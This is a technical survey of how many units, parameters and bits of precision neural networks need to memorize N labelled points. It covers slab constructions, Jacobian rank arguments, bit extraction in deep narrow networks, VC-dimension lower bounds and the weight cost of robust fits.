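Before 1988, the known constructions for separating N points into two arbitrary classes used N−1 threshold units. Eric Baum reduced this to N/d, rounded up, for points in general position, in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988). Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, retell the argument in a few lines. Give the smaller class the label 1 and the other class the label 0. Pick d points of the smaller class and take the hyperplane $u\cdot x=b$ through them. By general position, it contains no other training point. Two threshold units with parallel hyperplanes, one slightly to each side, give

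$$\mathbf 1[u\cdot x>b-\tau]-\mathbf 1[u\cdot x>b+\tau],$$

which is 1 inside a thin slab and 0 outside it. For small τ, the slab contains only the d chosen points. The smaller class has at most N/2 points, so repeating this until none are left takes about N/d units. If the smaller class was meant to have the label 0, we subtract the result from 1.

No construction with threshold units can improve on this for all points in general position. If the N points lie on the curve $(t,t^2,\dots,t^d)$ and their labels alternate along it, some unit's hyperplane has to pass through each of the N−1 gaps between neighbours, as in Huang and Huang's example of points on a line. A hyperplane meets this curve at most d times, because the intersections are the zeros of a polynomial in t of degree at most d. For the same reason, the points are in general position. The network therefore needs at least (N−1)/d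 units. For 50,000 points, this lower bound is 17 units in 3,072 dimensions and 5,000 units in 10 dimensions, the same numbers that Baum's construction uses.

Bubeck and colleagues extend the slab idea to real labels by using ReLU units, with a linear function inside the slab instead of the constant 1. Their building block is the difference

$$\frac{\max\big((u+\delta v)\cdot x-b,\,0\big)-\max\big(u\cdot x-b,\,0\big)}{\delta}.$$

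When δ is small enough, this equals $v\cdot x$ at the training points where $u\cdot x > b$ and 0 at those where $u\cdot x < b$. It is the derivative of a ReLU unit in the direction v, and a small finite δ gives it exactly because the ReLU is piecewise linear. Subtracting the difference at b+τ from the one at b−τ leaves $v\cdot x$ inside the slab and 0 outside, using four units. The d points in the slab then give d equations $v\cdot x_i=y_i$ for the d unknown entries of v. With one slab for every d points, the network has $4\lceil N/d\rceil$ units.

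Take the points (0,1), (1,1), (0,0) and (2,3) in the plane, and suppose that we want the labels 3 and 5 at the first two. They lie on the line $x_2=1$, so u = (0,1) and b = 1. The equations $v\cdot x_i=y_i$ give v = (2,3). With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the four units form the function

$$20\big[\max(0.1x_1+1.15x_2-0.5,0)-\max(x_2-0.5,0)-\max(0.1x_1+1.15x_2-1.5,0)+\max(x_2-1.5,0)\big].$$

Its values at the four points are 3, 5, 0 and 0. The factor of 20 is 1/δ, and narrower slabs generally need a smaller δ and larger output weights.

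The published proof states that general position makes the equations for v solvable, but the remaining pair, (0,0) and (2,3), is a counterexample. Since $v\cdot(0,0)$ is 0 for every v, no v can produce a nonzero label at (0,0). We can close this small gap without extra units by shifting the bias of the perturbed unit by δc. The function inside the slab then becomes $v\cdot x+c$, which can fit any labels at d points in general position.

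For CIFAR-10, with one real label per picture, the construction uses 4 × 17 = 68 ReLU units and 209,032 parameters, about four per label. For the same number of points in 10 dimensions, it uses 20,000 units. Parameter counting gives a lower bound of N/(d+1) ReLU units, which is 17 in 3,072 dimensions and 4,546 in 10. Each unit has d+2 parameters, but one is redundant because doubling the unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. When d is 4 or less, the construction uses at least as many units as the N needed with frozen hidden weights.

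*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) had already reached a similar count for classification. For c classes with one output each, its network needs 4N/d + 4c ReLU units, or 106 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

### Why points on a line are harder

To fit N points on a line with alternating labels, a threshold network needs at least N−1 units and a ReLU network needs at least N−2, whatever the input dimension. Yun and colleagues prove the ReLU bound with the inputs u, 2u, 3u, …, Nu and labels that alternate between −1 and 1. Along the line, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the output, so m units give at most m+1 straight pieces. The output must alternately rise and fall between neighbouring points, which takes at least N−1 pieces, so m is at least N−2.

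The extra input weights do not help here because $w\cdot(iu)=i\,(w\cdot u)$, so all d of a unit's input weights affect its response to iu only through the single number $w\cdot u$. Each unit then has only three effective parameters, which are $w\cdot u$, its bias and its output weight, and the parameter bound for smooth activations rises from N/(d+2) to N/3. Sontag proved that k sigmoid units, together with an output bias, can fit any 2k−1 distinct points to within any chosen error. If a small error is acceptable, about N/2 sigmoid units are therefore enough for every arrangement of the inputs, which is fairly close to the N/3 bound.

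Adding a little random noise to the inputs puts them in general position, but a hyperplane through d nearly collinear points may still pass very close to other points. The slab around it then has to be very thin, which requires very large weights.

### From a rank-N Jacobian to an exact fit

The slab constructions depend on the exact shape of the threshold unit and the ReLU. For smooth activations, Madden and Thrampoulidis use a more general argument. They show that if a network's Jacobian has rank N, a network with twice as many units can fit the N points exactly.

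Fix the output weights at some $v_0$ and write F(w) for the vector of N outputs as a function of the hidden weights w. Suppose that at some $w_0$ the Jacobian of F has rank N. Then N of its columns are independent, and the inverse function theorem, applied to the corresponding N weights, shows that F reaches every vector in some small ball around $F(w_0)$. The label vector y may be far outside this ball, but the straight line from $F(w_0)$ to y starts at the ball's centre. For a small enough ε there are therefore hidden weights w with

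$$F(w)=F(w_0)+\varepsilon\,\big(y-F(w_0)\big).$$

Solving for y gives

$$y=\frac1\varepsilon\,F(w)-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,F(w_0).$$

The right-hand side is itself a network with two copies of the hidden layer side by side. One copy has weights $w$ and output weights $v_0/\varepsilon$, and the other has weights $w_0$ and output weights $-(1-\varepsilon)v_0/\varepsilon$. Since $y$ was arbitrary, a network with twice as many hidden units can therefore fit any labels exactly.

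In a small example, a single sigmoid unit without a bias has the inputs (1,0) and (0,1). Its outputs are $\sigma(w_1)$ and $\sigma(w_2)$, and at $w_0=0$ they are both ½. The Jacobian there is ¼ times the identity, so it has rank 2. One unit cannot fit the labels 3 and −5, because its two outputs always have the same sign. With ε = 0.08, the target on the line is

$$(0.5,\,0.5)+0.08\,(2.5,\,-5.5)=(0.7,\,0.06),$$

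which the unit produces with weights of about 0.85 and −2.75. Then 12.5 times these outputs minus 11.5 times (0.5, 0.5) is (3, −5), and two units fit the labels.

It remains to show that a Jacobian of rank N exists. In its row for point i, unit j contributes the d entries

$$v_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j)\,x_i .$$

Each unit thus contributes d columns to this Jacobian but only one to the feature matrix, so fewer units are needed. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that the N-by-md matrix has rank N for almost all inputs and hidden weights once md is at least N, if σ is analytic and not a polynomial. They expand a determinant as a power series and find a term that no other term can cancel, so the determinant is not zero everywhere. As in Nguyen and Hein's proof, it is then nonzero almost everywhere. Doubling the units gives an exact fit whenever md is at least 2N and m is even, which takes 34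 units for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for the same number of points in 10 dimensions. For points on a line, the d columns of each unit are multiples of one another, so the rank is at most m and the argument correctly fails.

The activation has to be analytic only near a single point, since the biases can shift every unit's input there. It can be a polynomial if its degree is high enough for the dataset. For example, $t^3$ is enough for 100,000 generic points in 100 dimensions. The ReLU does not qualify unless d is at least N, because it is a straight line near every point where it is analytic.

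The proof does not construct the weights, and it allows ε to be tiny. It also gives a test for a particular dataset. One can draw random weights for half of the units, small enough to stay near the point where σ is analytic, and compute the rank of the Jacobian. If the rank is N, the full network can fit every labelling of those inputs.

Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy had already used the doubling argument in *Size of multilayer networks for exact learning* (1996), for a family of activations that includes sigmoids and Gaussians. For one output and no biases, they found that N/(d+1) units, rounded up, are necessary and twice that number are sufficient. For CIFAR-10 these numbers are 17 and 34.

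A network with c real outputs must fit Nc numbers, so parameter counting requires m(d+c+1) to be at least Nc. Madden and Thrampoulidis find that if c is greater than about d/2, freezing a hidden layer of N units and solving for the output weights takes fewer parameters than training every layer. The output layer then has Nc weights, which is enough to fit the Nc numbers. For ten real outputs on CIFAR-10, the counting bound is 163 units. Yun and colleagues need only 106 units to fit the class labels, because the bound does not apply to labels from a finite list.

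### Two hidden layers and the product of their widths

In 10 dimensions, each unit in the first hidden layer has only 10 input weights, so a network with a single hidden layer needs thousands of units. A second hidden layer avoids needing so many, because each of its units has one incoming weight for every unit in the first. If the first layer has $m_1$ units, each unit in the second can fit about $m_1$ points. With $m_2$ units in the second layer, the network fits about $m_1m_2$ points, so two layers of about $\sqrt N$ units each are enough to fit $N$ points.

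Guang-Bin Huang proved in 2003 that a network with two hidden layers can fit N points as closely as desired with $2\sqrt{3N}$ hidden units, or about 775 for 50,000 points. Yun and colleagues summarise the proof. Huang divides the points into K groups of N/K and draws the weights of N/K sigmoid units in the first layer at random. Within each group, the feature matrix is square and invertible with probability one, so a unit in the second layer can receive the right inputs for the whole group. Another 2K units in the first layer block the points of the other groups. The fit has a small error because a sigmoid never quite reaches its limits. The two layers have N/K + 2K and K units, and their total is smallest when K is $\sqrt{N/3}$.

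Yun and colleagues obtain an exact fit without filters by choosing the first layer's weights instead of drawing them at random. They use the hard tanh, which equals its input t when t is between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that range. Two ReLU units can reproduce it. They project the inputs to distinct numbers, sort them, and split them into $m_1$ groups of $m_2$ consecutive points. Unit j of the first layer slopes over group j and is flat over the other groups. For a point in group j, unit j therefore outputs a number that identifies the point's position within the group, and every other unit outputs −1 or 1.

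After scaling all labels to lie between −1 and 1, we assign each second-layer unit one point from every group and fit the labels of those $m_1$ points. This means solving $m_1$ equations for $m_1$ weights and a bias, which leaves one free unknown. We can therefore increase the weights without changing the unit's output at its assigned points, until the hard tanh outputs −1 or 1 at every other point. At each training point, one second-layer unit then outputs the label and the others output −1 or 1. Yun and colleagues alternate the directions of the slopes so that these other outputs always add up to 1, and an output bias of −1 cancels them.

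The hard tanh version needs $m_1m_2\ge N$, up to rounding. The ReLU version has twice as many units in each layer, so it needs $m_1m_2\ge 4N$. For 50,000 points, two layers of 448 ReLU units (896 in total) are enough. The inputs only have to be distinct, because the construction uses only their projections onto a line. For inputs on a line, a network with two hidden ReLU layers produces at most $2m_1m_2+m_2+1$ straight pieces, so it needs at least 316 hidden units to fit 50,000 points with alternating labels.

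For classification, adding a third hidden layer greatly reduces the number of units needed. Yun and colleagues assign a different number to each class, fit those numbers with the first two hidden layers, and use the third to convert each number into a class. Hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 ReLU units can then fit a million pictures in a thousand classes, about the size of ImageNet.

Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, covers smooth activations by applying the doubling argument to the last hidden layer. For a network with two hidden layers, the Jacobian with respect to the weights between them has one column for each such weight. Madden proves that for almost all inputs this matrix has rank N at almost all weights near zero, once the second layer has $\lceil N/(m_1-1)\rceil$ units. Doubling that layer gives the condition

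$$m_2\ \ge\ 2\left\lceil\frac{N}{m_1-1}\right\rceil .$$

The proof finds one nonzero determinant by placing all inputs on a single line. A single hidden layer fails on this arrangement, but here the first hidden layer maps the line to a curve in $m_1$ dimensions. If there are more than two hidden layers, the earlier ones need only one unit each.

Making the two widths roughly equal gives about $2\sqrt{2N}$ units in total. For 50,000 points, that is about 632 to leading order, and layers of 318 and 316 units meet the condition exactly. Madden also proves a lower bound with leading term $\sqrt{2N}$ by counting how many parameters a given number of units can have. For the same 50,000 points, with two hidden layers and 10 inputs, the bound is 307 hidden units.

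Counting the weights more tightly raises this bound. There are $m_1m_2$ weights between the two layers, which is at most $(m_1+m_2)^2/4$, half of what Madden's proof allows. The leading term then becomes $2\sqrt N$, and the minimum for 10 inputs becomes 435 hidden units. The same leading term holds at any depth, because the sum of the products of adjacent widths is at most the total width of the odd-numbered layers times the total width of the even-numbered layers. The necessary and sufficient numbers therefore differ by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

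Madden's theorem uses only the weights into the last hidden layer. In a network with many layers of similar width, these are a small share of the parameters, and he leaves open whether the full Jacobian has rank N once the network has about N parameters in total. Yamasaki claimed nearly this for sigmoid networks in 1993, but Yun and colleagues could not find a full proof. For ReLU networks, the answer is known up to constants. Yang and Yang note that interpolation gives memorising networks in which the width squared times the depth, and therefore the number of parameters, is of order N.

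### Which count applies

The table gives the number of hidden units that is enough for 50,000 points with one output.

| Network | Labels | Inputs | d = 3,072 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, frozen | Real | Distinct | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One hidden layer, threshold (Baum) | Two classes | General position | 17 | 5,000 |
| One hidden layer, ReLU (Bubeck and colleagues) | Real | General position | 68 | 20,000 |
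| One hidden layer, smooth (Madden and Thrampoulidis) | Real | Generic | 34 | 10,000 |
| Two hidden layers, ReLU (Yun and colleagues) | Real | Distinct | 896 | 896 |
| Two hidden layers, smooth (Madden) | Real | Generic | 634 | 634 |

The two-layer counts do not depend on d, while the one-layer counts fall as d grows. For ReLU networks, 4N/d is smaller than $4\sqrt N$ when d is greater than $\sqrt N$, which is about 224 here. For smooth activations, the one-layer count is smaller when d is greater than $\sqrt{N/2}$, or about 158. Images usually have more coordinates than either threshold, so one hidden layer needs fewer units for CIFAR-10. Tables of measurements usually have fewer coordinates, and two hidden layers need fewer units for data with 10 inputs. The one-layer results for general position do not apply if the inputs are only known to be distinct, so two hidden layers are then the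 safer choice at any d.

In 10 dimensions, the second hidden layer saves many units but relatively few parameters. The ReLU network with one layer of 20,000 units has 240,000 parameters, and the one with two layers of 448 units has about 207,000. For CIFAR-10, the two-layer network has more units and more parameters than the one-layer network. Nearly 1.4 million of its roughly 1.58 million parameters connect the pixels to the first layer. The construction uses these only to project each picture onto a line.

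## Very narrow, deep networks and the precision they need

Fitting arbitrary real labels takes N parameters, but labels from a finite list carry much less information. A two-class label is a single bit, so a weight with 1,000 binary digits can hold 1,000 labels, and 1,000 such weights can hold a million. Building a network that finds the right digit for each input is harder, but deep ReLU networks can do it with about √N parameters if the inputs are not too close together.

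### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Bit extraction, a technique from the 1990s, recovers the digits of a weight one at a time. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, apply it to inputs chosen to suit the method. They arrange N two-class labels in a table with q rows and s columns, and each input specifies a row and a column. Each row's s labels are stored as the binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects the weight for the input's row, and the remaining layers extract its digits and output the one in the input's column. By their formula, a network needs 33,002 parameters to fit the million labels in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns this way.

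The extraction can use the triangle map, which Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, adapt from Matus Telgarsky's work on deep networks:

$$\varphi(z)=\max\big(\max(2z,0)-\max(4z-2,0),\,0\big).$$

Between 0 and 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Applying it i times gives a zigzag with slopes of $\pm2^i$, which falls exactly where the i-th binary digit of z is 1. To tell whether the zigzag is falling, the network evaluates it at two slightly different numbers and compares the results.

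For example, 45 is 101101 in binary. Dividing it by $2^6$ and adding an offset of either $1/2^8$ or $1/2^7$ gives the two copies, 181/256 and 182/256. The offsets keep both copies on the same straight piece of every zigzag. The table lists the copies' numerators after each application of φ.

| Applications of φ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 150 | 212 | 88 | 176 | 160 | 192 |
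| Second copy | 148 | 216 | 80 | 160 | 192 | 128 |
| Digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The digit is 1 whenever the first copy is larger. The gap between the copies doubles at every step, so we know its size in advance, and one ReLU unit with a suitable weight turns the difference into exactly 0 or 1. The network can be so narrow because only the two current copies have to pass from layer to layer.

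### From a table to arbitrary inputs

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, were the first to use fewer than order $N$ parameters for inputs that only have to be separated and do not come with a row and a column. They project the inputs onto a line and scale them so that no two have the same integer part. These integers may spread over a very large range, so the next layers repeatedly fold it in half, leaving the lower half in place and wrapping a shifted copy of the upper half onto it. Two points can collide only if they come from different halves, and each such pair rules out one shift. There are at most $N^2/4$ such pairs, so some shift avoids every collision as long as the folded range is longer than $N^2/4$.

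Further folding takes more units, about $N^2/K$ to halve a range of length $K$. Bit extraction then treats the range as a table with $K$ slots, most of them empty, and needs about $\sqrt{K}$ parameters to store it. The two counts are about equal at $K=N^{4/3}$, where the total is of order $N^{2/3}$. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to fit a million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. They also show that order $N^{2/3}$ parameters are enough when every layer has only three units.

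Vardi and colleagues lower the exponent from 2/3 to 1/2 by storing the inputs in the weights along with the labels. The table then needs only N entries, with no empty slots.

### The construction on a block of three points

The construction again starts by projecting the inputs onto a line. For a random direction, the chance that a given pair of inputs ends up closer than about $1/(N^2\sqrt d)$ times its original distance is of order $1/N^2$. With the right constant, these chances add up to less than 1 over all pairs, so some direction works for every pair at once. After scaling, the projected inputs are at least 2 apart and lie between 0 and

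$$R=\frac{10\,r\,N^2\sqrt{\pi d}}{\delta},$$

where r is the largest norm of any input. Their integer parts are all different, and each has about $\log_2 R$ binary digits. Two different CIFAR-10 pictures with pixel values from 0 to 255 are at least 1 apart, which gives 55 digits per picture.

The next step sorts the projected inputs and divides them into blocks of s neighbours. For each block, the integer parts are written one after another to form a long integer u, and the labels to form a second integer w. Suppose a block has the projected inputs 1.3, 4.6 and 7.2, with labels 2, 3 and 1. The integer parts are 1, 4 and 7, so with three digits per input and two per label,

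$$u=001\,100\,111_2=103,\qquad w=10\,11\,01_2=45.$$

The numbers 103 and 45 become weights of the network.

To select the right block, the network goes through the blocks in order. For each one, a small subnetwork outputs 1 if the projected input lies in that block's interval and 0 if it lies in another block's interval. The network multiplies this output by the block's u and w and adds the results to two running totals. After the last block, the totals equal the u and w of the block that contains the input.

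The remaining layers extract one stored point at a time and compare it with the projected input x. For a stored integer k, the expression

$$M=\max\big(1-\max(2k-2x,0),0\big)+\max\big(1-\max(2x-2k-2,0),0\big)-1$$

is 1 if x lies between k and k+1, and 0 if x is at least half a unit outside that interval. For x = 4.6, the stored integers 1, 4 and 7 give M = 0, 1 and 0. One more ReLU unit combines M with the stored label t:

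$$\max(8M-8+t,\,0).$$

This is t when M = 1 and 0 when M = 0, because t is less than 8. The three points contribute 0, 3 and 0, and the output is 3, the correct label for 4.6.

No layer has more than 12 units. (*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar construction of width 6 for two classes.) Each block adds about three layers to the selection, and each point in a block adds about three layers per digit to the extraction. With q blocks of s points, the depth is roughly

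$$3q+3s\log_2R,\qquad qs=N.$$

It is smallest, of order $\sqrt{N\log R}$, when the two terms are equal. If 1/δ, r and the number of classes are at most powers of N, this order is $\sqrt{N\log N}$. The number of parameters is of the same order, plus d for the first unit.

The constants are large. For CIFAR-10, the best choice is about 1,667 blocks of 30 pictures, which requires about 10,000 layers. If the layers are fully connected, the extraction half alone has about 780,000 parameters, or more than 15 per picture. Vardi and colleagues preferred a simple proof to small constants, and they count only nonzero weights. Even so, the dataset would clearly have to be much larger for the network to need fewer than N parameters. Most of the stored digits also describe pictures instead of labels, since each picture takes 55 digits and its class takes four.

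### Why √N is the minimum

An architecture shatters a set of inputs if it can realise every two-class labelling of them, and its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. An architecture that can fit any labels on every separated set of N points shatters all such sets, so its VC dimension is at least N.

An upper bound on the VC dimension comes from counting the two-class labellings that the network can produce on N fixed inputs as its P parameters vary. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off at any of the inputs, each output is a polynomial in the parameters. Warren's 1968 theorem limits the number of sign patterns that M polynomials of degree D in P variables can produce to $(MD/P)^P$, up to constants in the base. Applying this to each of the L layers in turn gives at most about $N^{PL}$ labellings, and shattering the inputs requires all $2^N$. Bartlett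 and colleagues conclude that the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order $PL\log P$. Their table construction comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

The depth cannot exceed the number of parameters, so this bound is at most $P^2\log P$. Goldberg and Jerrum had already proved a bound without the logarithm. Fitting N points therefore takes at least order √N parameters, however precise the weights are, and the construction by Vardi and colleagues is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$ of the minimum. Vardi and colleagues show that this factor is unavoidable if the number of classes grows like a power of N, because the labels then contain on the order of N log N bits. A few extra layers could output any chosen bit, so the extended networks would shatter on the order of N log N points.

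The network has to be deep because, by the same bound, a network with L hidden layers needs at least order $N/(L\log N)$ parameters, so a fixed depth saves almost no parameters. Vardi and colleagues achieve this bound, within logarithmic factors, for every depth up to √N. They divide the data into $N/L^2$ groups of $L^2$ points. For each group, they build a narrow network that fits its points and outputs zero on all the others. They then place these networks side by side and add their outputs to fit the whole dataset. Depth does not save parameters this way in threshold networks, because their VC dimension is of order P log P at any depth. A threshold unit outputs a single bit, so it cannot pass a long number on to the next layer.

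### The price in bits

A fixed architecture with P parameters of B bits each has at most $2^{PB}$ different settings. N arbitrary two-class labels have $2^N$ possible values, and each needs its own setting, so

$$PB\ge N.$$

For a million points with binary labels, a network with 1,000 parameters needs at least 1,000 bits in each, and a network with 16-bit weights needs at least 62,500 parameters. These bounds hold for any activation function, depth or inputs. With c classes, the labels carry $N\log_2 c$ bits. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that is about 166,000 bits, or about 10,400 weights of 16 bits.

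If the connections can also vary, the wiring stores information too. Vardi and colleagues allow for this by adding about $\log P$ bits per weight, which matters little when each weight already has many bits. They also show that the trade-off is achievable, since $N^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters with $N^{\epsilon}$ bits each are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for any ε between 0 and 1/2. Beyond 1/2, extra precision no longer helps because of the VC bound. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) finds that the same trade-off is achievable for transformers.

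Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, make a similar point about approximating functions. Deep ReLU networks can reach a given accuracy with far fewer parameters than classical methods such as polynomials, but this advantage disappears when they count bits. Their most extreme example has only three parameters. By choosing them suitably,

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor\big)$$

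comes as close as desired to any continuous function on [0,1]. For networks this precise, the number of parameters is a poor measure of size.

### Exchanging width for depth

The narrow network extracts its digits one at a time. A wider network can extract r digits at once by testing which of $2^r$ equal intervals a number lies in, but this takes on the order of $2^r$ units. In the revised version of their 2026 paper, Yang and Yang use this to process several stored points in parallel. For fixed d and inputs in the unit ball, they construct networks of width m and depth L with

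$$m^2L^2\log m\ \lesssim\ N\big(\log(1/\delta)+\log c\big),$$

where ≲ means "at most a constant times". If δ is about a fixed power of 1/N, c is at most a power of N, and the width also grows like a small power of N, the logarithms cancel and $m^2L^2$ of order N is enough.

Doubling the width then halves the depth needed. Ignoring constants, a million points need a width of 10 and a depth of 100, or a width of 100 and a depth of 10. The number of parameters is about $m^2L$, or N/L, so it is 10,000 for the deeper network and 100,000 for the shallower one.

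Yang and Yang also prove that any architecture able to fit all such datasets must satisfy

$$m^2L^2\ \gtrsim\ \max\left\{\frac{N\log c}{\log N+\log c},\ \min\big\{N,\log^2(1/\delta)\big\}\right\}.$$

The first term comes from counting the possible labellings. It is of order N when c is a power of N, so in that case the construction is optimal up to a constant. For two classes, a logarithmic gap remains. The second term depends on the separation and matters when the inputs can be very close together.

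### When the points are too close

Sontag's theorem shows that a network needs at least (N−1)/2 parameters to fit every set of N inputs, but it leaves open how close together the points in a difficult set have to be. Siegel (2023) answers this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. If the inputs lie in the unit ball and can be as close together as $e^{-cN}$, where c is a certain constant (here not the number of classes), the network needs at least N/6 parameters, even for two classes.

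The proof places T evenly spaced points on a line and selects N/2 pairs of neighbours, with opposite labels within each pair. The number of selections grows like $T^{N/2}$. A network of a given size can change sign only a limited number of times along the line, however large T is, so each sign pattern on the grid fits only a limited number of selections. Up to factors that depend on its size, the architecture must therefore produce at least about $T^{N/2}$ sign patterns, while Warren's theorem limits it to about $T^P$. When T is exponentially large in N, the powers of T outweigh the other factors, so P must be at least a fixed fraction of N.

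The exact requirement is still unknown when the separation δ is between polynomially and exponentially small in N. If log(1/δ) is about √N, Yang and Yang's lower bound on $m^2L$ is of order √N, while their narrow networks use about $N^{3/4}$ parameters. The older construction by Park and colleagues needs only about $N^{2/3}$, because closer points only add folds at the start, each of which takes a fixed number of units. By contrast, storing the inputs in the weights takes extra digits for every point.

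Digital images are far from this regime. Park and colleagues calculate that in ImageNet the largest distance between two images is less than $2^{17}$ times the smallest possible distance.

### Which assumptions allow fewer than N parameters

Fitting N points with fewer than order N parameters requires both separated inputs and labels from a finite set. The table gives the order of the minimum number of parameters for deep ReLU networks, ignoring logarithmic factors and the parameters needed to process the d input coordinates.

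| Inputs the network must be able to fit | Labels from a fixed finite list | Any real labels |
|---|---|---|
| One conveniently chosen set of N points | √N (Bartlett and colleagues) | N |
| Every set with separation at least a fixed power of 1/N | √N (Vardi and colleagues) | N |
| Every set with separation at least $e^{-cN}$ | N (Siegel) | N |
| Every set of distinct points | N (Sontag) | N |

The first two entries for finite labels are the same, so fitting all well-separated sets is hardly more difficult than fitting the easiest one. The zero-volume argument for real labels gives the last column. It applies to any fixed set of inputs, regardless of their separation.

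Real labels can still be fitted approximately with fewer than N parameters. To fit labels between 0 and 1 to within ε, divide the interval into about 1/ε classes and store each label's class number. The required size grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but it grows without bound as ε goes to zero, so this method does not give an exact fit.

### Numerical precision and training

The narrow networks are very sensitive to rounding. With 30 CIFAR-10 pictures per block and 55 digits per picture, u has 1,650 digits, and its two copies start $2^{-1652}$ apart. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps 53 significant binary digits, so both copies would round to the same number before the network extracted anything. Yang and Yang warn that their construction may also be sensitive to numerical errors. Perturbed inputs are a further problem, and *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses the narrow network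 as a building block in addressing it.

Neither Vardi and colleagues nor Yang and Yang shows that gradient descent can find such weights. Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that depth helps ordinary training up to a point. They trained five residual networks, which have shortcut connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10. Each had about 50,000 parameters, and the deeper, narrower ones reached higher training accuracy. In a second experiment, networks with 15 channels per layer (a channel is roughly the image-network counterpart of a unit) fitted more than 99% of the training pictures, but networks with five channels failed at the depths tried, which went up to 50 residual blocks. The failure may come from the training method, since their theorem needs only width 3, but these networks also had ordinary precision and far fewer layers than the theorem uses. Trained networks seem to store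 much less per weight than these constructions do. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures about 0.83 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels.

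## The extra size needed for a smooth or robust fit

An exact fit constrains a network at only N points, and the smallest memorising networks can give wrong outputs very close to those points. For CIFAR-10, the narrow networks that store labels in the digits of a weight must stretch the projected images by a factor of about $10^{11}$ to keep them apart. Moving an image by a billionth of a brightness level along the projection direction then takes it out of its stored interval, and the output falls to zero.

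*The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar problem for one hidden layer. Like Sontag's single sine unit, a few units with a sawtooth-like activation can approximately fit any number of generic points. But if the weights are at most a power of d and the outputs must clear the decision boundary by a margin that is not too small, then fitting even a substantial fraction of the labels requires the width times d to be at least about N, up to a logarithmic factor.

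### Fits with small weights

Bubeck and colleagues measure the weights of a network with one hidden layer by their total weight,

$$\mathbf W(f)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}|v_j|\sqrt{\|w_j\|^2+b_j^2}.$$

For ReLU units, the total weight does not depend on how a unit's size is split between its input and output weights. Bartlett showed in 1998 that total weight is a better guide than the number of units to how accurate a network is on new data.

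The slab construction, which fits d points with every four ReLU units, does badly on this measure. The earlier four-unit example, with values 3, 5, 0 and 0 at the points (0,1), (1,1), (0,0) and (2,3), has a total weight of about 121. Three units can fit the same labels with a total weight of about 14:

$$3\max(x_2,0)+2\max(x_1,0)-6.5\max(x_2-1,0).$$

The excess grows quickly with N. Suppose the inputs are random points on the unit sphere and the labels are chosen at random from 1 and −1. A slab's output weights are about 1/δ, where δ is the difference between its paired units, and δ has to be small enough that no training point falls between their hyperplanes. A typical point is about $1/\sqrt d$ from a slab's hyperplane, so the closest of N points is about $1/(N\sqrt d)$ away. Each slab therefore has a weight of about $N\sqrt d$, and N/d slabs have a total weight of about $N^2/\sqrt d$.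 For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the total weight is about 45 million.

For random labels, the minimum total weight is of order $\sqrt N$. To fit the labels even moderately well, with at most half the squared error of a network that always outputs zero, a network must satisfy $\sum_i y_if(x_i)\ge N/4$. A single ReLU unit with $\|w\|^2+b^2=1$ and an output weight of 1 can contribute only about $2\sqrt N$ to this sum, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The total weight must therefore be at least $\sqrt N/8$, or about 28 for 50,000 points.

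Bubeck and colleagues also analyse a network built from pairs of units. The main weights of each pair are random, and only the small difference between the two units depends on the data. This network also needs a tiny δ, and its total weight is about $N\sqrt N$, or 11 million in the same example.

Their alternative, the harmonic network, avoids the tiny δ. The purpose of pairing two nearby units is to isolate the first-order term in the expansion of $\psi((w+\delta v)\cdot x)$, where ψ is the activation, and a small δ makes the higher-order terms negligible. The same term can be isolated by averaging

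$$a^{-1}\,\psi\big((w+av)\cdot x\big)$$

over all complex numbers a of absolute value 1. The k-th term of the expansion contains $a^{k-1}$, which averages to zero unless k = 1, so v can be large. The ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so they first use a polynomial activation and then write the resulting polynomial as an average of ReLU units.

For nearly orthogonal inputs, with N at most a power of d, the harmonic network has about $N/(d\varepsilon)$ units and a total weight of about $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. It fits the labels only approximately, with an average squared error of at most ε when each point's squared error is capped at 1. The bound on the number of units also contains the factor $(\log N)^{k^2+k}$, where k is the degree of the polynomial. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, k must be at least 5, which makes this factor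 about $10^{31}$. The theorem shows that a network can have both small width and small weights as N and d grow, but it gives no useful network size for a dataset like this.

### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the smallest number that is at least $|f(x)-f(x')|/\|x-x'\|$ for every pair of different inputs. If it is 2, moving an input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant takes far more parameters than fitting them with no limit on the constant.

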